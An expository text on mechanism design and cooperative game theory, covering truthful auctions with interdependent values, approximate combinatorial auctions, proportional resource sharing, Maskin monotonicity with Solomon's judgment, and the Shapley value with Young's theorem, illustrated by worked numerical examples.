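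No payments can make agent 1 report s truthfully, just as none could make bidders truthful under the rule that favors the second-highest bidder. Agent 1 will report truthfully when s is 2 only if winning costs at most 5 more than losing, and when s is 4 only if winning costs at least 7 more.

Eden and colleagues describe an example by Eric Maskin in which two firms compete for the right to drill for oil, which sells for 4 a unit. Firm 1 has a fixed cost of 1 and pays 2 per unit produced, while firm 2 has a fixed cost of 2 and pays 1 per unit. Firm 1 runs a private test and learns that the field holds about s units. Drilling is then worth 2s − 1 to firm 1 and 3s − 2 to firm 2. Firm 1 should get a field of less than one unit and firm 2 should get a larger one, so firm 1 has a reason to hide a test result that shows a large field.

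A condition called single crossing rules this out. It requires that an agent's signal affect its own value at least as much as any other agent's. An agent with the highest value then still has the highest value when its own signal rises, so the efficient rule is monotone. The numerical example violates the condition because agent 1's signal s raises agent 2's value twice as much as agent 1's.

If we swap the two values, so that the item is worth 2s to agent 1 and s + 3 to agent 2, single crossing holds. Agent 1 should win when s is above 3. It then pays 6, its value at the lowest signal that would have won. With a signal of 4 it gains 8 − 6 = 2 by reporting truthfully, and with a signal of 2 it would lose 6 − 4 = 2 by exaggerating to win.

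Under these payments, honesty is an agent's best strategy only if the other agents are honest too. If one agent exaggerates its signal, an honest rival may win and pay more than the item is worth to it.

Single crossing is enough for efficiency when there is one item and each agent's signal is a single number, but not in some simple auctions of two items. Jehiel and Moldovanu showed in 2001 that efficiency is generally impossible when signals have several dimensions, even if honesty only has to be best on average.

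Without single crossing, an auction can lose almost all the possible value. In an example similar to one from Eden and colleagues, agent A's signal is 0 or 1. If it is 0, the item is worth 1 to A and nothing to B. If it is 1, the item is worth 2 to A and 1,000 to B. A truthful auction that doesn't randomize must give A the item when the signal is 0, or it creates no value. By monotonicity, A must then also win when the signal is 1, which creates a value of 2 instead of 1,000.

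Randomization helps, but for any number of bidders, there are cases where no truthful auction does better than giving the item to a random bidder. Eden and colleagues get a better guarantee by assuming that a signal matters less when the other signals are higher. Their mechanism randomly divides the bidders into possible winners and certain losers. It estimates each possible winner's value from that bidder's own signal and the losers' signals, so no possible winner can raise a rival's estimate. On average, each estimate is at least half the true value, and the mechanism achieves at least a quarter of the largest possible total value.

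This method depends on the ability to exclude people. Cohen and colleagues show that if everyone shares the chosen public project, no mechanism that is truthful for every outcome of its random draws can guarantee more than choosing a project at random. If the designer can keep some people out, as with a swimming pool, a version of the mechanism again guarantees a quarter, provided that each agent's value splits into a part that depends on its own signal and a part that depends on the others' signals.

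### Eventual monotonicity

When values are interdependent, a truthful rule need not be monotone everywhere. *Ex-post implementation with interdependent values* (Goyal and Narayanan, 2021) studies a single item whose value to an agent never falls as the agent's own signal rises. The value function must also be convex, so it may be flat at first, but its slope never decreases. Let ℓ be the highest signal at which the agent's value is still at its minimum, given the others' signals.

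A rule is eventually monotone if raising an agent's signal to any level above ℓ never lowers the agent's chance of winning. A rule is implementable if some payments make honesty best for each agent when the others are honest, whatever the others' signals are. They prove that a rule is implementable if and only if it is eventually monotone.

Suppose every agent values the item at the highest of all their signals, and the highest signal among one agent's rivals is 6. That agent values the item at 6 whenever its own signal is 6 or less, so ℓ is 6. The rule could give it a 30% chance of winning at a signal of 2 and a 10% chance at a signal of 5. If the rule charges 1.80 in the first case and 0.60 in the second, the agent gains nothing on average either way and has no reason to lie. Above 6, its chance of winning must be at least 30% and must never fall as its signal rises.

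The proof that the condition is necessary is the same as for Myerson's lemma, except that the two honesty conditions now sum to (v′ − v)(x′ − x) ≥ 0, where v and v′ are the values at two signals and x and x′ are the chances of winning. If the two values are equal, the inequality doesn't restrict x and x′. If an agent's value always rises with its own signal, eventual monotonicity is the same as ordinary monotonicity, so it doesn't help in the example with s + 3 and 2s.

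### Allocations that are too hard to compute

When bidders want packages of items, the efficient allocation can take too long to compute, so an auctioneer may have to settle for a good approximation. But VCG payments make truthful bidding optimal only because the mechanism maximizes total reported value, which is also what each bidder wants it to maximize.

Suppose Cleo values a lamp and a desk at 10 together and at nothing separately. Ana values the desk at 7, and Ben values the lamp at 7. An auctioneer who always accepts the highest remaining bid that still fits gives Cleo both items, although giving them to Ana and Ben would produce a total value of 14. Without Cleo, Ana and Ben would receive that value of 14, so the VCG formula charges her 14 for a package she values at 10. She would do better to report a value of 0 and win nothing.

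The highest-bid rule is monotone, so the right payments can make it truthful if each bidder wants only one package. But its allocation can be very inefficient. If one bidder offers 1.01 for 100 items and 100 others offer 1 for one item each, the rule accepts the 1.01 and rejects bids totaling 100. Ranking bids by price per item can also be very inefficient, since it would accept 1.01 for a single item over 100 for the whole set.

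Daniel Lehmann, Liadan O'Callaghan and Yoav Shoham found a compromise. Their auction ranks each bid by its amount divided by the square root of the number of items it covers. It then goes down the list and accepts every bid that doesn't conflict with one it has already accepted. A higher bid moves a bidder up the list, so the rule is monotone. Each winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won.

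In the example, Cleo's score is 10/√2 ≈ 7.07, just above the 7 that Ana and Ben each score. She gets both items and pays 7√2 ≈ 9.90, so she has no reason to lie. The total value is 10, which is 71% of the maximum possible 14.

With m items, the rule always achieves at least 1/√m of the largest possible total. A winning bid b for k items displaces at most k bids from the best allocation, because packages in that allocation don't overlap and each displaced one needs at least one of the k items. Each displaced bid for kⱼ items has a score no higher than the winner's, so it is at most b√kⱼ/√k. The kⱼ add up to at most m, so the sum of at most k square roots √kⱼ is at most √(km). The displaced bids therefore add up to at most b√m. If a bid in the best allocation also wins in the auction, we count it as displacing itself. Adding up over all the winners gives the result.

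For two items the guarantee is 71%, almost exactly the fraction achieved in Cleo's case, but for 100 items it is only 10%. No fast method can guarantee a much larger fraction for every auction unless fast methods also exist for a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard.

### Sharing a resource in proportion to bids

A network operator could divide the capacity of a link with the VCG mechanism, but every user would have to report a value for every possible amount. Frank Kelly proposed a simpler method in 1997. Each user names a payment, and the operator divides the capacity in proportion to the payments. If the capacity is 1, a user who pays b out of a total of B gets b/B, so everyone pays B per unit.

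If users take the price as given, each buys until a little more capacity is worth no more than the price, and the result is efficient. But a user whose bid affects the price has a reason to bid less, because a higher bid also raises the price of the capacity it would have bought anyway. At equilibrium, a user with share x buys until its value for a little more capacity, multiplied by 1 − x, equals the price, so users with larger shares reduce their bids more.

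Suppose a large user values one unit of capacity at 2, and a crowd of tiny users value it at 1. The efficient allocation gives the large user everything, for a total value of 2. But the tiny users keep the price at 1, so the large user's share x satisfies 2(1 − x) = 1, which makes it one half. The total value is then 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, or 75% of the maximum. If the large user's value per unit is A instead of 2, its share is 1 − 1/A, and the fraction of the maximum achieved is 1 − 1/A + 1/A². This fraction is lowest when A is 2.

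Johari and Tsitsiklis had earlier proved that Kelly's method achieves at least 75% of the maximum total value at equilibrium, for any number of users, as long as each additional unit of capacity is worth no more to a user than the one before. Their *Efficiency of Scalar-Parameterized Mechanisms* (2009) shows that this is the best guarantee in a broad class of mechanisms where each user bids a single number and everyone pays the same price per unit.

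Either the allocation rule or the payment rule could be responsible for the loss. *Revenue and Stability of a Mechanism for Efficient Allocation of a Divisible Good* (Yang and Hajek, 2006) keeps Kelly's allocation rule and changes only the payments. In one version, each user pays its own bid multiplied by S, the sum of the others' bids. If B is the sum of all bids, raising a bid by a tiny ε brings the user εS/B² more capacity and costs it εS, so extra capacity costs every user B² per unit. At equilibrium, all users who get capacity therefore have the same marginal value for it, as efficiency requires.

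For example, suppose one user values a share x at 4√x and another values it at 2√x. The efficient allocation gives them 80% and 20%, for a total value of 4.47. Under Kelly's payments they get about 61% and 39%, for a total of 4.38, only 2% less. Under Yang and Hajek's payments they get the efficient shares. The allocation rule is the same in both cases, and a higher bid always brings a larger share, so the loss comes from the payments, not from a failure of monotonicity.

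These mechanisms are efficient at equilibrium but not truthful, so users have to find the equilibrium. Yang and Hajek doubt that the users of a network, who come and go, know one another's preferences. They describe a way of adjusting bids that leads to the equilibrium without this knowledge.

### Lotteries without money

Sometimes agents can't pay at all. *Incentive Compatible Two-Tiered Resource Allocation Without Money* (Cavallo, 2014) considers a scarce good and a plentiful one, such as time on a high-performance computer and time on an ordinary one. Each agent can use only one of the two. Every agent values the plentiful good at 1 and the scarce good at a privately known amount of at least 1.

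The efficient rule gives the scarce good to the agent who values it most and the plentiful good to everyone else. It is monotone, but on its own it would lead every agent to exaggerate their value for the scarce good. The designer can discourage this by making agents risk their plentiful good for a chance at the scarce one. In the simplest version, the highest bidder gives up the plentiful good and gets the scarce one with probability 1/v, where v is the second-highest bid. This lottery, which takes the place of a second-price auction, is worth more than the plentiful good only to an agent whose own value is above v.

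The risk wastes some of the goods. Suppose four agents value the scarce good at 2, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.2. The lottery gives the first agent an expected value of 2/1.8 ≈ 1.11, and the three plentiful goods bring the total to 4.11. Giving the scarce good to a random agent produces a total of 1.625 + 3 = 4.625, and the efficient allocation produces 5. If the values are 10, 1.25, 1.25 and 1.25, the lottery produces 8 + 3 = 11, while random assignment produces about 6.44.

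Cavallo proves that no truthful lottery beats random assignment on average if the values are independent draws from a distribution with an increasing hazard rate. The hazard rate at v, f(v)/(1 − F(v)), measures how likely a value is to be right at v, given that it isn't lower. Here f is the density of the distribution and F(v) is the chance of a value below v. The hazard rate increases for uniform and normal distributions, among others.

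The proof uses monotonicity. Among the mechanisms worth considering, expected total value with n agents is n plus the sum over agents of the average of

q(v)·(1 − F(v))/f(v),

where q(v) is the agent's chance of getting the scarce good. In a truthful mechanism q can't fall as v rises. If the hazard rate increases, the other factor falls, so giving better chances to agents with higher values puts the most weight where that factor is smallest. A flat q does at least as well, and random assignment has a flat q. The efficient rule is monotone, but making it truthful costs at least as much as it gains.

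Lotteries can do better than random assignment when the distribution of agents' values is heavy-tailed, meaning that very high values are fairly common. In one two-agent example, Cavallo finds that the scarce good produces an average value of 3.174 under the lottery and 3 under random assignment. Lotteries also outperform random assignment more often when the agents' values come from different distributions.

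If someone else can use the plentiful goods that agents give up, the designer can sell many lottery tickets, each with a small chance of winning the scarce good, at a price set by the highest losing bid. If values have an upper limit, the ticket holders' values all approach that limit as the number of agents grows. It then matters less which of them wins, and the result approaches full efficiency.

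## Which monotonicity matters when agents know one another's preferences?

So far, each agent has known something that the other agents did not. Sometimes, though, the agents know everything about one another and only the designer is uninformed. Serrano (2003), in *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, gives the example of a house renovation in which the owner and the contractor both know how many days the plumber failed to turn up, but a court settling their dispute can't check.

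The designer could ask every agent to report everybody's preferences and, if there are at least three agents, ignore a single report that contradicts all the others. Nobody can then change the outcome by lying alone, so honesty is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing only its own action. But if all the agents tell the same lie, that is an equilibrium too. The designer therefore needs a mechanism with no bad equilibria.

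A state is a full description of how the agents rank the outcomes. For each state, the rule lists the outcomes the designer finds acceptable, and there may be several. A mechanism Nash-implements the rule if, in every state, its Nash equilibria produce all the acceptable outcomes and no others. This differs from the earlier sense of "implementable", which required only that some payments make honesty best for each agent.

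### Maskin monotonicity

The central condition comes from Maskin's *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality*, which circulated in 1977 and was published in 1999. Suppose that outcome a is acceptable in one state. The state then changes, but a does not fall in any agent's ranking, meaning that each agent still likes a at least as much as every outcome it previously liked no better than a. A rule is Maskin monotone if a must remain acceptable after every such change.

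Every rule that a mechanism can Nash-implement has this property. If a is acceptable in the first state, some combination of messages is an equilibrium there and leads to a. No agent can reach an outcome it likes better than a by changing only its own message. If a does not fall in any agent's ranking, this is still true in the second state, so the same messages are an equilibrium there too. Since every equilibrium outcome must be acceptable, a is acceptable in the second state.

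The converse needs a second condition, no veto power: if all agents but one rank an outcome first, it is acceptable. Maskin's theorem states that with three or more agents, a mechanism can Nash-implement any rule that is Maskin monotone and satisfies no veto power. Maskin and Sjostrom (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, prove this with a mechanism in which each agent names an outcome, a state and a whole number:

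- If all agents name the same state and the same outcome, and the outcome is acceptable in that state, the mechanism chooses it.
- If exactly one agent disagrees, that agent gets the outcome it named only if, in the state the others reported, it would like that outcome no better than theirs. Otherwise the others' outcome stands.
- In all other cases, the numbers determine whose outcome wins, and any agent can make itself the winner by changing its number.

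If everyone reports the true state, a dissenter can only get something it likes no better, so truthful reporting is an equilibrium. Now suppose everyone reports a false state, with an outcome a that is unacceptable in the true one. By Maskin monotonicity, a must have fallen in somebody's ranking, so some agent prefers another outcome b to a in the true state but not in the reported one. That agent can dissent, name b and get it, so the false report is not an equilibrium. In the remaining cases, all agents but at most one could secure their favorite outcome by changing their number. In equilibrium they must therefore already have it, and the outcome is then acceptable by the no-veto-power condition.

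When agents divide up goods, no veto power usually holds trivially, because each agent's favorite allocation gives everything to itself. The number of agents matters more, because with only two, a mechanism can't identify the dissenter. If two agents may have any strict ranking of the outcomes, only a dictatorship is both Nash-implementable and weakly Pareto efficient, meaning that it never chooses an outcome when another is better for both.

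### The judgment of Solomon

In the Bible, two women claim the same child, and King Solomon proposes to cut it in half. One woman begs him to give the child to the other instead, and he concludes that she is the mother. The trick worked because the false mother did not think to make the same plea.

Call the women Anna and Bess. The outcomes are a (Anna gets the child), b (Bess gets it) and c (the child is cut). Both women know who the mother is, and they rank the outcomes as follows, from best to worst.

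| State | Anna's ranking | Bess's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Anna is the mother | a, b, c | b, c, a |
| Bess is the mother | a, c, b | b, a, c |

Solomon's rule accepts only a in the first state and only b in the second. From the first state to the second, a stays at the top of Anna's ranking and rises from last to second in Bess's. Since a falls in neither ranking, a Maskin monotone rule would have to accept it in the second state too. Solomon's rule doesn't, so no mechanism can implement it in Nash equilibrium.

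Letting the women move in turn would not help either. Suppose some game gives Anna the child when she is the mother. Bess ranks that outcome last, so she would choose any strategy that led to a different outcome against Anna's. Anna's strategy must therefore win her the child whatever Bess does, and Anna can use the same strategy to win the child when Bess is the mother.

The rule becomes Maskin monotone once payments are possible. Suppose that a mother values having her child at 10, seeing the other woman raise it at 2, and seeing it cut at 0. The other woman values having the child at 4, seeing it cut at 1, and seeing the mother have it at 0. Add an outcome in which Bess gets the child and pays 6. If Anna is the mother, this is worth 4 − 6 = −2 to Bess, which is less than the 0 she gets from a. If Bess is the mother, it is worth 10 − 6 = 4, which is more than the 2 she gets from a. So a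 falls in Bess's ranking relative to the new outcome when the mother is Bess instead of Anna. The same argument with the names exchanged applies to b.

The remaining difficulty is that the mother should not have to pay for her own child. Glazer and Ma (1989), in *Efficient allocation of a "prize"*, solved it by combining payments with sequential moves. With the values above, their mechanism works like this:

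1. Anna either gives up the child, in which case Bess gets it for free, or claims it.
2. If Anna claims the child, Bess either accepts this, in which case Anna gets it for free, or challenges the claim. After a challenge, Bess gets the child and pays 6, and Anna pays a fine of 1.

If Anna is the mother, a challenge would leave Bess with −2 instead of 0, so Bess accepts Anna's claim. If Bess is the mother, she would challenge, because that would give her 4 instead of 2. Anna foresees this and gives up the child, which leaves her with 0 instead of −1. Either way the mother gets the child and nobody pays.

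This reasoning uses subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player acts in their own interest at every step and expects the others to do the same. When Anna is the mother, there is also a Nash equilibrium in which Bess threatens to challenge any claim and Anna gives up. Subgame perfection rules it out because Bess would lose by carrying out the threat.

Maskin and Sjostrom describe a two-stage mechanism of this kind that works even for rules that are not Maskin monotone, provided that the agents can pay large fines. Two agents report the state, and if they agree, the mechanism selects the rule's outcome for that state. If they disagree, one of them pays a fine and then chooses between two options designed so that the choice reveals whose report was true. The other agent gets a bonus if the choice supports its report and pays a fine if it doesn't. An agent therefore gains by exposing a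 shared lie and loses by contradicting the truth. The proof that Maskin monotonicity is necessary no longer applies, because the outcomes an agent can reach by deviating now depend on what the other will do later, and that may change with the state even if the chosen outcome has not fallen in anyone's ranking.

Bag and Sabourian (2004), in *Distributing Awards Efficiently*, show that Glazer and Ma's mechanism has inefficient equilibria when there are more than two claimants, and they modify it to remove those equilibria. The fines also have to be credible. Maskin and Sjostrom warn that if the agents can renegotiate after a bad outcome, the threat of that outcome may stop working, and this is a bigger problem with two agents than with three.

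### Which efficient rules pass?

The weak Pareto rule accepts an outcome unless some alternative is strictly better for everyone. It is Maskin monotone. Suppose the rule accepts a in one state, and a does not fall relative to any other outcome in anyone's ranking when the state changes. If some b were strictly better than a for everyone in the second state, it would also have been strictly better for everyone in the first, since a has not fallen relative to b, and the rule would not have accepted a. The rule also satisfies no veto power, because it accepts any outcome that is some agent's favorite. With three or more agents, a mechanism can therefore Nash-implement it.

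Without payments, this rule accepts throwing away an item that Ana, Ben and Cleo all want, because no alternative is better for all three. With payments, the rule rejects this, because whoever gets the item could give the others a little money, making all three better off. The weak and strong versions of Pareto efficiency then coincide, and the rule that accepts every efficient allocation at any prices is Maskin monotone.

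The strong Pareto rule rejects an outcome if some alternative makes one agent better off and nobody worse off. This rule is not Maskin monotone when agents may have any preferences, including indifference. Suppose Ben prefers a garden to a workshop and Cleo prefers the workshop. Both projects are efficient, so an efficient rule must accept at least one of them, say the workshop. Now Cleo becomes indifferent. The garden is better for Ben and no worse for her, so the workshop is no longer efficient. But a Maskin monotone rule would have to keep the workshop, because it has not fallen in anyone's ranking: Cleo still likes the garden no better than the workshop. If the rule had accepted the garden, the same argument would apply with Ben becoming indifferent. So no rule that always picks strongly efficient outcomes can be Maskin monotone on this domain.

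Several familiar voting rules fail too, including the one that picks the candidate whom the most voters rank first. If the rule must select exactly one outcome in each state, at least three outcomes can win, and every strict ranking is possible, then only dictatorships are Nash-implementable.

### Equilibria in which agents randomize

Maskin's definition requires each acceptable outcome to result from an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. Mezzetti and Renou (2010), in *Implementation in Mixed Nash Equilibrium*, instead require that each acceptable outcome occur with positive probability in some equilibrium and that no equilibrium ever lead to an unacceptable one.

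In their example, two agents each send message 1 or message 2, and the outcomes are w, x, y and z.

| | Second agent sends 1 | Second agent sends 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First agent sends 1 | w | x |
| First agent sends 2 | z | y |

In the first state, the first agent ranks the outcomes x, w, y, z from best to worst, and the second ranks them y, w, x, z. The first agent does better with message 1 whatever the other does, and the second agent then also sends 1, so w is the only equilibrium outcome. In the second state, the rankings are w, z, y, x and y, z, w, x, and each agent wants to match the other's message. One equilibrium leads to w and another to y. In a third, both agents randomize and all four outcomes can occur.

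The mechanism thus implements a rule that accepts only w in the first state and everything in the second. This rule is not Maskin monotone, because x rises in both agents' rankings from the second state to the first but becomes unacceptable. The mechanism can still implement it because, in the second state, x occurs only as part of a lottery that also includes z. In the first, z falls to the bottom of the first agent's ranking, which eliminates the randomized equilibrium.

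Weak set-monotonicity, which replaces Maskin monotonicity, therefore applies to all the acceptable outcomes at once. Suppose preferences change, but for every agent and every acceptable outcome, anything the agent liked no better than that outcome is still no better, and anything the agent liked strictly less is still strictly worse. Then all of these outcomes must remain acceptable. Mezzetti and Renou prove that this condition is necessary for implementation in their sense.

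The strong Pareto rule satisfies weak set-monotonicity on every domain. When Cleo becomes indifferent, the garden is no longer strictly worse for her than the workshop, so the condition doesn't apply and the rule may drop the workshop. But weak set-monotonicity alone doesn't guarantee that a mechanism exists. Mezzetti and Renou's sufficiency theorem assumes a slightly stronger version of the condition, along with no veto power, at least three agents and a minimum strength for strict preferences.

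A third project shows why they need more. Suppose Cleo values a pond at 10, the workshop at 5 and the garden at 4. A mechanism could let her replace the workshop with a lottery that gives a 90% chance of the garden and a 10% chance of the pond. The lottery is worth 3.6 + 1 = 4.6 to her, so she declines. If the garden's value to her rises to 5, the same as the workshop's, the lottery is worth 5.5 and she accepts. Her acceptance breaks the equilibrium that led to the workshop, as it should.

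If her preference for the workshop over the garden could be arbitrarily slight, any fixed probability of the pond would be too large. And if the workshop were already tied for her favorite, the designer could not offer her anything she liked better. The strong Pareto rule is therefore implementable in this sense when each agent always has a single favorite outcome and the other conditions hold, but not when agents may have any preferences at all. Solomon's original rule isn't implementable in this sense either, because weak set-monotonicity is the same as Maskin monotonicity for rules that accept one outcome in each state when all rankings are strict.

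### Efficient mechanisms and the core

With payments, the rule that accepts every efficient allocation at any prices is Maskin monotone, but whether the designer can let the prices be anything depends on how the mechanism treats people who don't trade. Miyagawa (2002), in *The Relation Between Implementability and the Core*, considers mechanisms that neither charge nor pay anyone who ends up with only what they started with. In an auction, for example, losers pay nothing and receive nothing. Miyagawa shows that if all the Nash equilibria of such a mechanism are efficient, whatever the agents' preferences, then all its equilibrium outcomes lie in the core, meaning that no group could do better by trading among themselves.

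Suppose two buyers value an item at 5 and 3, and the seller has no use for it. Efficiency requires only that the first buyer get the item. The core also requires a price between 3 and 5, because at a lower price the seller and the second buyer could make a better deal.

Suppose the first buyer wins and pays 2.50 in some equilibrium. Given the second buyer's message, the first buyer can't win for less, and would get 0 by losing. If the first buyer's value were 2.70 instead of 5, winning at 2.50 would still be its best choice, so the same messages would still be an equilibrium. But the item should then go to the second buyer, who values it at 3. A price of 6 leads to a similar contradiction. The first buyer would pay 6 only if it had no way to lose, so it would still win if its value were 2, which is below the second buyer's 3.

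The first step fails if losers can receive money. If losers are paid 1, the first buyer would still choose to win when its value is 5, because winning gains it 2.50, but would choose to lose when its value is 2.70, because winning gains it only 0.20.

The VCG mechanism, which charges losers nothing, can produce an efficient outcome outside the core. In an earlier example, Ana and Ben won the desk and the lamp for 2 each, although Cleo would have paid the seller up to 10 for the pair. This does not contradict the theorem, because the VCG mechanism also has inefficient equilibria. In a second-price auction for the item above, for example, the second buyer could bid 10 and the first buyer 0. The second buyer would then win and pay nothing, and the first would have to pay 10 to win.

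No other mechanism can select only the second-price outcome either. When the buyers' values are 5 and 3, the first buyer should win and pay 3. If the second buyer's value falls to 2, the first buyer should pay 2. But the outcome in which the first buyer wins and pays 3 has not fallen in anyone's ranking, so a Maskin monotone rule would still have to select it.

Miyagawa's theorem assumes that buyers may have any quasilinear preferences and that a group's trades don't harm outsiders. If the core is empty for some preferences, no mechanism of this kind is always efficient, and the designer must sometimes pay people who don't trade. The result doesn't extend to sequential moves, where Maskin monotonicity is no longer necessary. For example, if the buyer with value 3 bids first, and the buyer with value 5 sees that bid and can win by matching it, the first bidder expects to lose and may as well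 bid 0. The second buyer then wins and pays 0, which is efficient but outside the core.

In *Reduced-Form Implementation* (Miyagawa, 2002), a mechanism can also be a market, described only by what each agent can obtain at the current prices. With this broader definition, Maskin monotonicity is sufficient as well as necessary for implementation, even with two agents. In economies where people trade goods they own, Miyagawa finds that market equilibrium is the only possible result if a mechanism is always efficient, treats people with the same endowments alike, does not make what one person can obtain depend on what others own, and does not forbid any feasible allocation.

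### Correlated equilibrium

Maskin's theorem assumes that agents reach a Nash equilibrium, and his mechanism relies on a contest to name the highest number, which few designers would use in practice. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* (Banerjee, Chen and Sun, 2025) avoids both problems in a setting with lotteries and quasilinear payments. In a correlated equilibrium, agents act as if an adviser had privately recommended a message to each, and nobody gains by ignoring the advice if the others follow theirs. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so the designer must rule out bad outcomes in at least as many equilibria, and Maskin monotonicity remains necessary.

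Banerjee and colleagues prove that the condition is also sufficient, with two or more agents if the rule accepts one outcome in each state and with three or more if it accepts several. They still require each acceptable outcome to result from an equilibrium without randomization, so Mezzetti and Renou's weaker condition doesn't replace the stronger one.

Their mechanism asks each agent to report the state twice. One agent's report can challenge another's, much as Bess could challenge Anna's claim by paying 6. An agent pays a large fine if another agent challenges its report, and smaller fines discourage the remaining kinds of lie. In equilibrium, everyone's reports lead to the right outcome, and nobody pays anything. Solomon's problem with payments fits their assumptions, so a mechanism in which both women report at the same time could solve it too.

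The choice of equilibrium concept matters because people can reach correlated equilibrium by simple learning. In regret matching, agents play the same game repeatedly, and each compares what it earned with what it would have earned from another message. The more it regrets its choice, the more likely it is to switch. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 2000 that the long-run pattern of play then approaches the set of correlated equilibria. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a buyer and a seller who learn this way. The buyer and seller reached the intended outcome although neither knew the other's preferences or the equilibrium. Learners can still trigger the fines along the way, so the promise that nobody pays them holds only once play has settled down.

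## What do efficiency and monotonicity mean in a cooperative game?

In a cooperative game, players can make binding agreements, whereas agents who send reports or messages each act alone. The question is how to divide what the players earn together.

Kalai (2007), in *Games in Coalitional Form*, describes three towns, E, W and S, that need water purification plants. Separate plants would cost them $20 million, $30 million and $50 million, respectively. A shared plant would cost $40 million for E and W, $60 million for E and S, and $80 million for either W and S or all three. One plant for all three is the cheapest choice, saving $20 million over separate plants, but the towns still have to agree on how to split the cost.

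A coalition S is any group of players, and its worth v(S) is the total that its members can secure by themselves. In the example, we can take the worth to be the money saved, which is 10 for E and W, 10 for E and S, 0 for W and S, 20 for all three, and 0 for a town on its own. A single number can describe what a coalition can secure only if its members can pay one another and value money in the same way, as they do with quasilinear utility.

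A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is how much the coalition's worth rises when the player joins. E contributes 0 to the empty coalition, 10 to W or S alone, and 20 to W and S together. A solution is a rule that gives every player a payoff in every game.

### Full distribution

Game theorists call a solution "efficient" if the payoffs always add up to v(N), where N is the coalition of all players. This condition, also called full distribution, concerns only the total, so giving W the whole $20 million would satisfy it.

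Some natural rules violate efficiency. For example, we could pay each player what it adds to the coalition of all the others. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, points out that these payments don't generally add up to v(N). The towns would get 20, 10 and 10, a total of 40, which is twice what they save together. The VCG mechanism had the same problem when Ben sold Ana a lamp, and an outsider had to cover the shortfall.

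Full distribution is economically efficient only if the players earn the most by all working together. This is true when the game is superadditive, meaning that two coalitions with no members in common are worth at least as much together as apart. The assumption is often reasonable, because a merged coalition could keep working as two units.

Dividing the full worth of the grand coalition can be inefficient if a merger forces everyone into one operation. *Cohesive efficiency in TU-games* (Béal, Casajus and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which three agents need 1, 2 and 3 units of a good, and a plant that makes q units costs 3q²/20 + 2q + 2. One plant for all six units costs 19.40. If the first two agents share a plant and the third has its own, each plant costs 9.35, for a total of 18.70. A solution that divides the cost of the single plant therefore wastes 0.70.

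### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the best-known solution in 1953. Imagine that the players arrive one at a time in a random order, and each gets its contribution to the coalition of those already there. The Shapley value is a player's average payoff over all possible orders. ("Value" here means a payoff, not a willingness to pay.) With n players, player i gets the sum, over all coalitions S that don't include i, of

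|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here |S| is the number of players in the coalition S, and the fraction is the chance that exactly the members of S arrive before i. With three players, the chance is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each of the other players alone, and 1/3 for both together. E therefore gets (10 + 10)/6 + 20/3 = 10, and W and S get 5 each. This means E pays $10 million, W pays $25 million and S pays $45 million.

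The Shapley value satisfies full distribution because the players' contributions in any order of arrival add up to v(N). It is also strongly monotone. If a player's contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same, its payoff doesn't fall, because the payoff is an average of those contributions with fixed weights.

Suppose a job worth 1 requires Ana and at least one of Ben and Cleo. The coalitions of Ana and Ben, Ana and Cleo, and all three are worth 1, and every other coalition is worth 0. Now suppose Ben and Cleo learn to do the job without Ana, so their coalition is also worth 1.

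| Arrival | Chance | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana joins nobody | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana joins Ben | 1/6 | 1 | 1 |
| Ana joins Cleo | 1/6 | 1 | 1 |
| Ana joins both | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Ana's payoff** | | **2/3** | **1/3** |
| Ben joins nobody | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben joins Ana | 1/6 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben joins Cleo | 1/6 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben joins both | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Ben's payoff** | | **1/6** | **1/3** |

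Cleo's contributions and payoffs are the same as Ben's. Ana's payoff falls because the other two no longer need her, and theirs rise because each has become useful to the other. The payoffs add up to 1 before and after the change. Some players may still want to break away, since before the change Ana and Ben get 5/6 between them but could earn 1 without Cleo.

After the change, any two players can do the job. Kalai's example of the same game is a parliament where three parties have 12, 38 and 49 votes and a law needs 50. Any two parties can pass a law and none can do so alone, so the Shapley value gives each party 1/3 despite their different sizes.

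### Young's theorem

Shapley showed that his solution is the only one with these four properties. It satisfies full distribution and gives nothing to a player who never contributes anything. It is symmetric, so two players get the same payoff if swapping them would not change any coalition's worth. It is also additive, so if we add two games, each player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs in the two.

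Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, replaced additivity and the condition on players who contribute nothing with strong monotonicity. His theorem, published in its final form in 1985, states that the Shapley value is the only solution that is symmetric, distributes the full value and is strongly monotone.

The proof takes games apart into simple blocks. For any coalition R, let u(R) be the game in which a coalition is worth 1 if it includes everyone in R, and 0 otherwise. Every game is a sum of such blocks, each multiplied by a positive or negative number, and there is only one way to write it. The job that requires Ana is

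u(Ana, Ben) + u(Ana, Cleo) − u(Ana, Ben, Cleo).

The last block corrects for counting the job twice when all three are present.

Under any solution with Young's three properties, a player whose contributions are the same in two games must get the same payoff in both, because strong monotonicity applies in both directions. In the zero game, where every coalition is worth 0, symmetry and full distribution give everyone 0. A player who contributes nothing in some other game has the same contributions there as in the zero game, and so gets 0 in both.

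The next case is a single block u(R) multiplied by a number c. Players outside R contribute nothing and get 0. The players in R are interchangeable, so they divide c equally. The Shapley value gives the same payoffs.

Suppose we have proved that the solution agrees with the Shapley value in all games with at most k blocks, and take a game with k + 1. If a player is missing from one of the blocks, we can remove that block without changing any of the player's contributions. The remaining game has k blocks, so the player gets their Shapley value there, and therefore in the original game too.

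The remaining players belong to every block. They are interchangeable, so they get equal payoffs, and by full distribution those payoffs add up to whatever the others don't get. The same is true under the Shapley value, so the two solutions agree for everyone.

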